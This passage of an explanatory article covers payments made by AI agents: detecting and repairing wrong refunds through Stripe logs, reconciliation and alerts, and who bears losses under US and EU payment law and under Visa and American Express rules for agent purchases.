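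Stripe's security history, a page in the Dashboard, shows who changed an approval rule and when a reviewer approved or denied a request. The API for retrieving that history returns only the actions listed in Stripe's *Activity logs*, which don't include refunds or approvals. It does report when somebody creates, changes or reveals an API key, which can warn the owner that someone is preparing to misuse one. But entries take at least ten minutes to appear. At one $30 refund a second, a thief with a new key could take $18,000 before the owner's software could detect the key.

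According to Stripe's developer documentation, each event includes the ID of the request that caused it, so the shop can connect its own log to Stripe's. Stripe's *How Workbench works* explains that an owner can open a payment to see the related requests and events, or filter requests by time, IP address and source. The listed filters don't include the API key, so the shop's own log should record which agent made each call.

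### Finding the refunds that don't belong

Reconciliation means comparing records that ought to agree. A shop could compare its log with Stripe's refunds every hour and look for these mismatches:

| Mismatch | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| Stripe has a refund that the log lacks | Somebody used the key without going through the check |
| The log has an approved refund that Stripe lacks | The refund failed, and the customer may be waiting for money |
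| Both have the refund, but no claim matches it | The agent refunded the wrong order |

Finding the last mismatch requires a record that the agent didn't create. In the mix-up between Anna and Beth, for example, a copy of Anna's claim saved before the agent saw it would still have shown the right order number.

Alerts can work faster than an hourly comparison. The shop averages 1.2 refunds an hour, or 12 over a ten-hour day. If complaints arrive independently, six or more refunds in one hour would happen by chance only about once in 670 opening hours, or roughly every two months. An alert at the sixth refund in an hour would cause few false alarms, and about $240 would have gone out by then. A faulty delivery of lamps would also trigger the alert, but the owner would probably want to know about that too.

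An alert limits the loss only if somebody can act on it. The owner should be able to revoke the refund key from a phone at any hour. The owner should also deny any pending approval requests, because a hurried approval could send money after the agent has stopped.

### A wrong batch, from detection to repair

Suppose a supplier recalls a $40 black lamp that 30 customers have bought. The owner raises the daily cap to $1,500 and asks the agent to find the buyers and refund them. The agent picks the buyers of a brass lamp instead. The owner let the agent draw up the list of permitted orders, so the check against that list allows every refund.

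1. At 9:10, the agent begins issuing one refund a minute. The alert goes off at the sixth, but the owner expected a burst of refunds and dismisses it.
2. By 9:40, the agent has sent $1,200 to 30 people who own perfectly good lamps.
3. At noon, the reconciliation software compares the refunded items with the supplier's notice. None match.
4. The owner revokes the refund key, since nobody knows yet whether the agent has finished. Employees turn off the agent's outgoing e-mail.
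5. The owner searches the log for refunds under the day's temporary policy and compares the list with Stripe's. Both contain the same 30, so no refund went around the check.
6. Employees cancel what they can in the Dashboard and contact the other customers.
7. They correct the linked records, then refund the 30 people who own the recalled lamps. The shop owed them that $1,200 anyway.

The outcome might look like this, with invented numbers of cancellations and repayments:

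| Damage | Repair | What the shop can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| 18 refunds that Stripe can still cancel | Cancel them, recovering $720 | Staff time |
| 7 refunds that customers agree to pay back | Send payment links, recovering $280 | Processing fees |
| 5 refunds that customers keep | Ask again, or write them off | $200 |
| 30 brass lamps wrongly added to stock | Count the shelf and correct the total | Nothing |
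| 2 sales of lamps that weren't there | Refund the buyers | Processing fees, and perhaps the customers |
| Wrong loyalty points and tax records | Add correcting entries | Staff time |
| 30 mistaken e-mails | Send an apology | The customers' first impression |

The shop shouldn't charge the five customers' stored cards without permission, because they could dispute the charges as unauthorised. The shop may have a legal right to recover the money, but few owners would go to court over $40.

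Comparing the agent's list with the supplier's notice at 9:00 would have prevented all of this. A shop that finds a useful reconciliation rule should consider running it before money is transferred.

### When the merchant's own agent pays

The shop bears the $200 loss. Its agent used a valid key to make requests the shop had authorised, so Stripe has no obvious reason to reimburse the shop. US consumer payment law doesn't help either, because it protects people who lose money from their own accounts, and these customers gained money.

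The shop might recover some of the loss from the company that built the agent, depending on the contract, or from an insurer. Wagner and Mushahwar, who advise companies on payment security, suggest checking beforehand whether cyber, crime or fraud insurance covers a payment that an agent started, and making sure the contract gives the shop access to the agent's logs.

A shop can also be liable for what its agent tells customers. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal found that the airline had negligently misled Moffatt, and it rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but a shop shouldn't expect to avoid responsibility for a promise just because its software made it.

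Bank transfers have different rules. Suppose the shop's agent pays a forged $5,000 invoice from the business account. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which every US state has adopted, covers commercial payment orders like this one. The bank and the shop can agree on a security procedure, such as a login and a code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the shop is generally bound by the payment even if nobody authorised it.

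Article 4A makes an exception when the shop can prove that an outsider sent the order without getting access through the shop. The exception would rarely help if the agent used the shop's own login. A written limit on which payments the bank may accept could help more, because the bank generally has to follow such a limit to rely on the rule.

### When a consumer's agent buys the wrong thing

Now suppose the shop is the seller. Carla tells her shopping agent to find a white lamp for less than $50, but it buys a black one for $40. The shop delivers what the agent ordered.

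If Carla paid from a US bank account or with a debit card, Regulation E limits her losses from unauthorised transfers. It does not treat a payment as unauthorised if it was made by someone she gave her card or login to, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. A legal summary on Mondaq concludes that the law presumes an agent's payment is authorised even if it goes beyond what the consumer intended.

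The regulation is hard to apply to software because it defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. A court might treat the purchase as Carla's own or as the act of the company running her agent. The bank would have a good argument either way. Carla's position would be stronger if a criminal had taken over the agent, because she never chose to give the criminal access.

If Carla used a credit card, Regulation Z limits her liability for unauthorised use to $50. But a purchase counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority can exist when Carla's behaviour gives others good reason to believe the agent may buy for her, even if she privately told it not to.

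Regulation Z also lets Carla dispute a charge for goods that she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. She might refuse the lamp and dispute the charge, although the shop could answer that it sent what the agent ordered. Mondaq warns that buyers who simply dislike an agent's choice have a reason to present it as a delivery problem, and that in practice merchants bear the loss when the buyer wins. A shop with too many such disputes may also face penalties or lose its payment processor.

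### The European position

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. If Carla denies authorising a payment, the bank has to prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly. A record that somebody used her card isn't necessarily enough to prove that she consented.

If a payment was unauthorised, the bank generally has to refund Carla by the end of the next business day. She may have to bear up to €50 if somebody used a lost or stolen card, or the whole loss if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The directive doesn't say whether permission given to an AI agent in advance counts as consent to each purchase. Carla agreed to let the agent buy a lamp, so the bank could argue that she had authorised the payment and only regretted the colour.

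Another rule might help if the agent spent too much. It covers payments that go through the seller, as card payments do. The payer can claim a refund within eight weeks if she hadn't approved an exact amount and the sum was more than she could reasonably have expected. Carla would struggle to use this rule for a $40 lamp because she had set a $50 limit.

Her simplest option is to return the black lamp under consumer law. In the EU, consumers can return most goods they buy online within 14 days without giving a reason, though they often have to pay the postage. So the shop would probably have to take the lamp back whether or not the agent followed its instructions. A business that buys through an agent doesn't have this right of return.

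| How Carla paid | Who would probably bear the cost |
|---|---|
| US debit card | Carla, unless the shop accepts a return |
| US credit card | Carla, or the shop if her dispute succeeds |
| Any card, as a consumer in the EU | The shop, except perhaps for return postage |

### What Visa and American Express add

Card networks can set further rules for the companies that use them. Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026) report in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* that Visa released a framework for agent payments on April 18, 2026. According to the Mondaq summary, Visa requires a company that lets people buy through AI agents to register with the network, verify the user's instructions, and enforce limits that match what the user allowed. The company must also preserve records and the details of each transaction.

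If Carla's agent provider followed these rules, it would have a record that she asked for a white lamp. That record could help her in a claim against the provider, which can still be liable to its customers even if it complies with Visa's rules. The record could also show that the shop did nothing wrong.

Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* gives merchants a way to recognise approved agents by a cryptographic signature. A shop could use a valid signature to distinguish an approved agent from an unknown bot, but an approved agent can still choose the wrong lamp.

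American Express went further in April 2026 by promising to cover some mistakes. Musat (2026) writes in The Paypers that the agent must be registered and submit an "authenticated purchase intent", a record of what the customer allowed it to do. American Express says it will protect eligible customers from the charge and merchants from the chargeback if the agent then makes an error. Carla's black lamp looks like the kind of mistake this is meant to cover, provided the record shows she authorized a white one.

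The promise covers only purchases by registered agents. If a criminal compromises the agent, American Express treats the purchase as fraud under its existing rules. The company hadn't published the eligibility terms when Musat wrote, and a customer who entered the wrong colour herself may not be covered. American Express is often the card issuer, the network and the merchant's payment company at once, so it can more easily compare the records and absorb the loss.

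### The disagreement over disputed purchases

In September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America and other lenders called for stronger safeguards, according to ConsumerAffairs, citing Reuters. They warned that agents might type card details directly into websites or steer shoppers towards payment methods with weaker protection. They also worried that customers wouldn't know whom to contact after a bad purchase, and they asked for clearer disclosure when AI is involved in a purchase.

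Banks also have trouble judging these disputes. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) covers a November discussion at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a US payments company. A bank may be able to see that Carla's agent spent $40 but not that she asked for a white lamp.

Visa's Jack Forestell expects the existing approach to work in most cases. He told the Los Angeles Times that Visa will still ask whether the consumer meant to buy and whether the merchant processed the purchase correctly. He acknowledged a harder case in which both did everything right but "something happened in the middle", and said Visa was changing the data it collects to prevent this.

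According to The Paypers, Chargebacks911, which handles disputes for merchants, argues that the existing rules suit agents poorly because they assume a person decided to make each purchase, whereas an agent may act on permission given much earlier. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity company Nametag, told Kiplinger that banks hold customers responsible for whatever an authorised agent does. Both companies sell products that address the problems they describe.

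The disagreement is mostly about Forestell's harder case, and Carla's lamp is an example. She meant to buy a lamp and the shop sent the one her agent ordered, so Visa's two usual questions don't settle who should pay. Better records would show that the agent caused the mistake, but somebody still has to agree to cover the loss. American Express has offered to for eligible purchases. Elsewhere, Carla may have to rely on the shop's return policy or a claim against the company that provides her agent.
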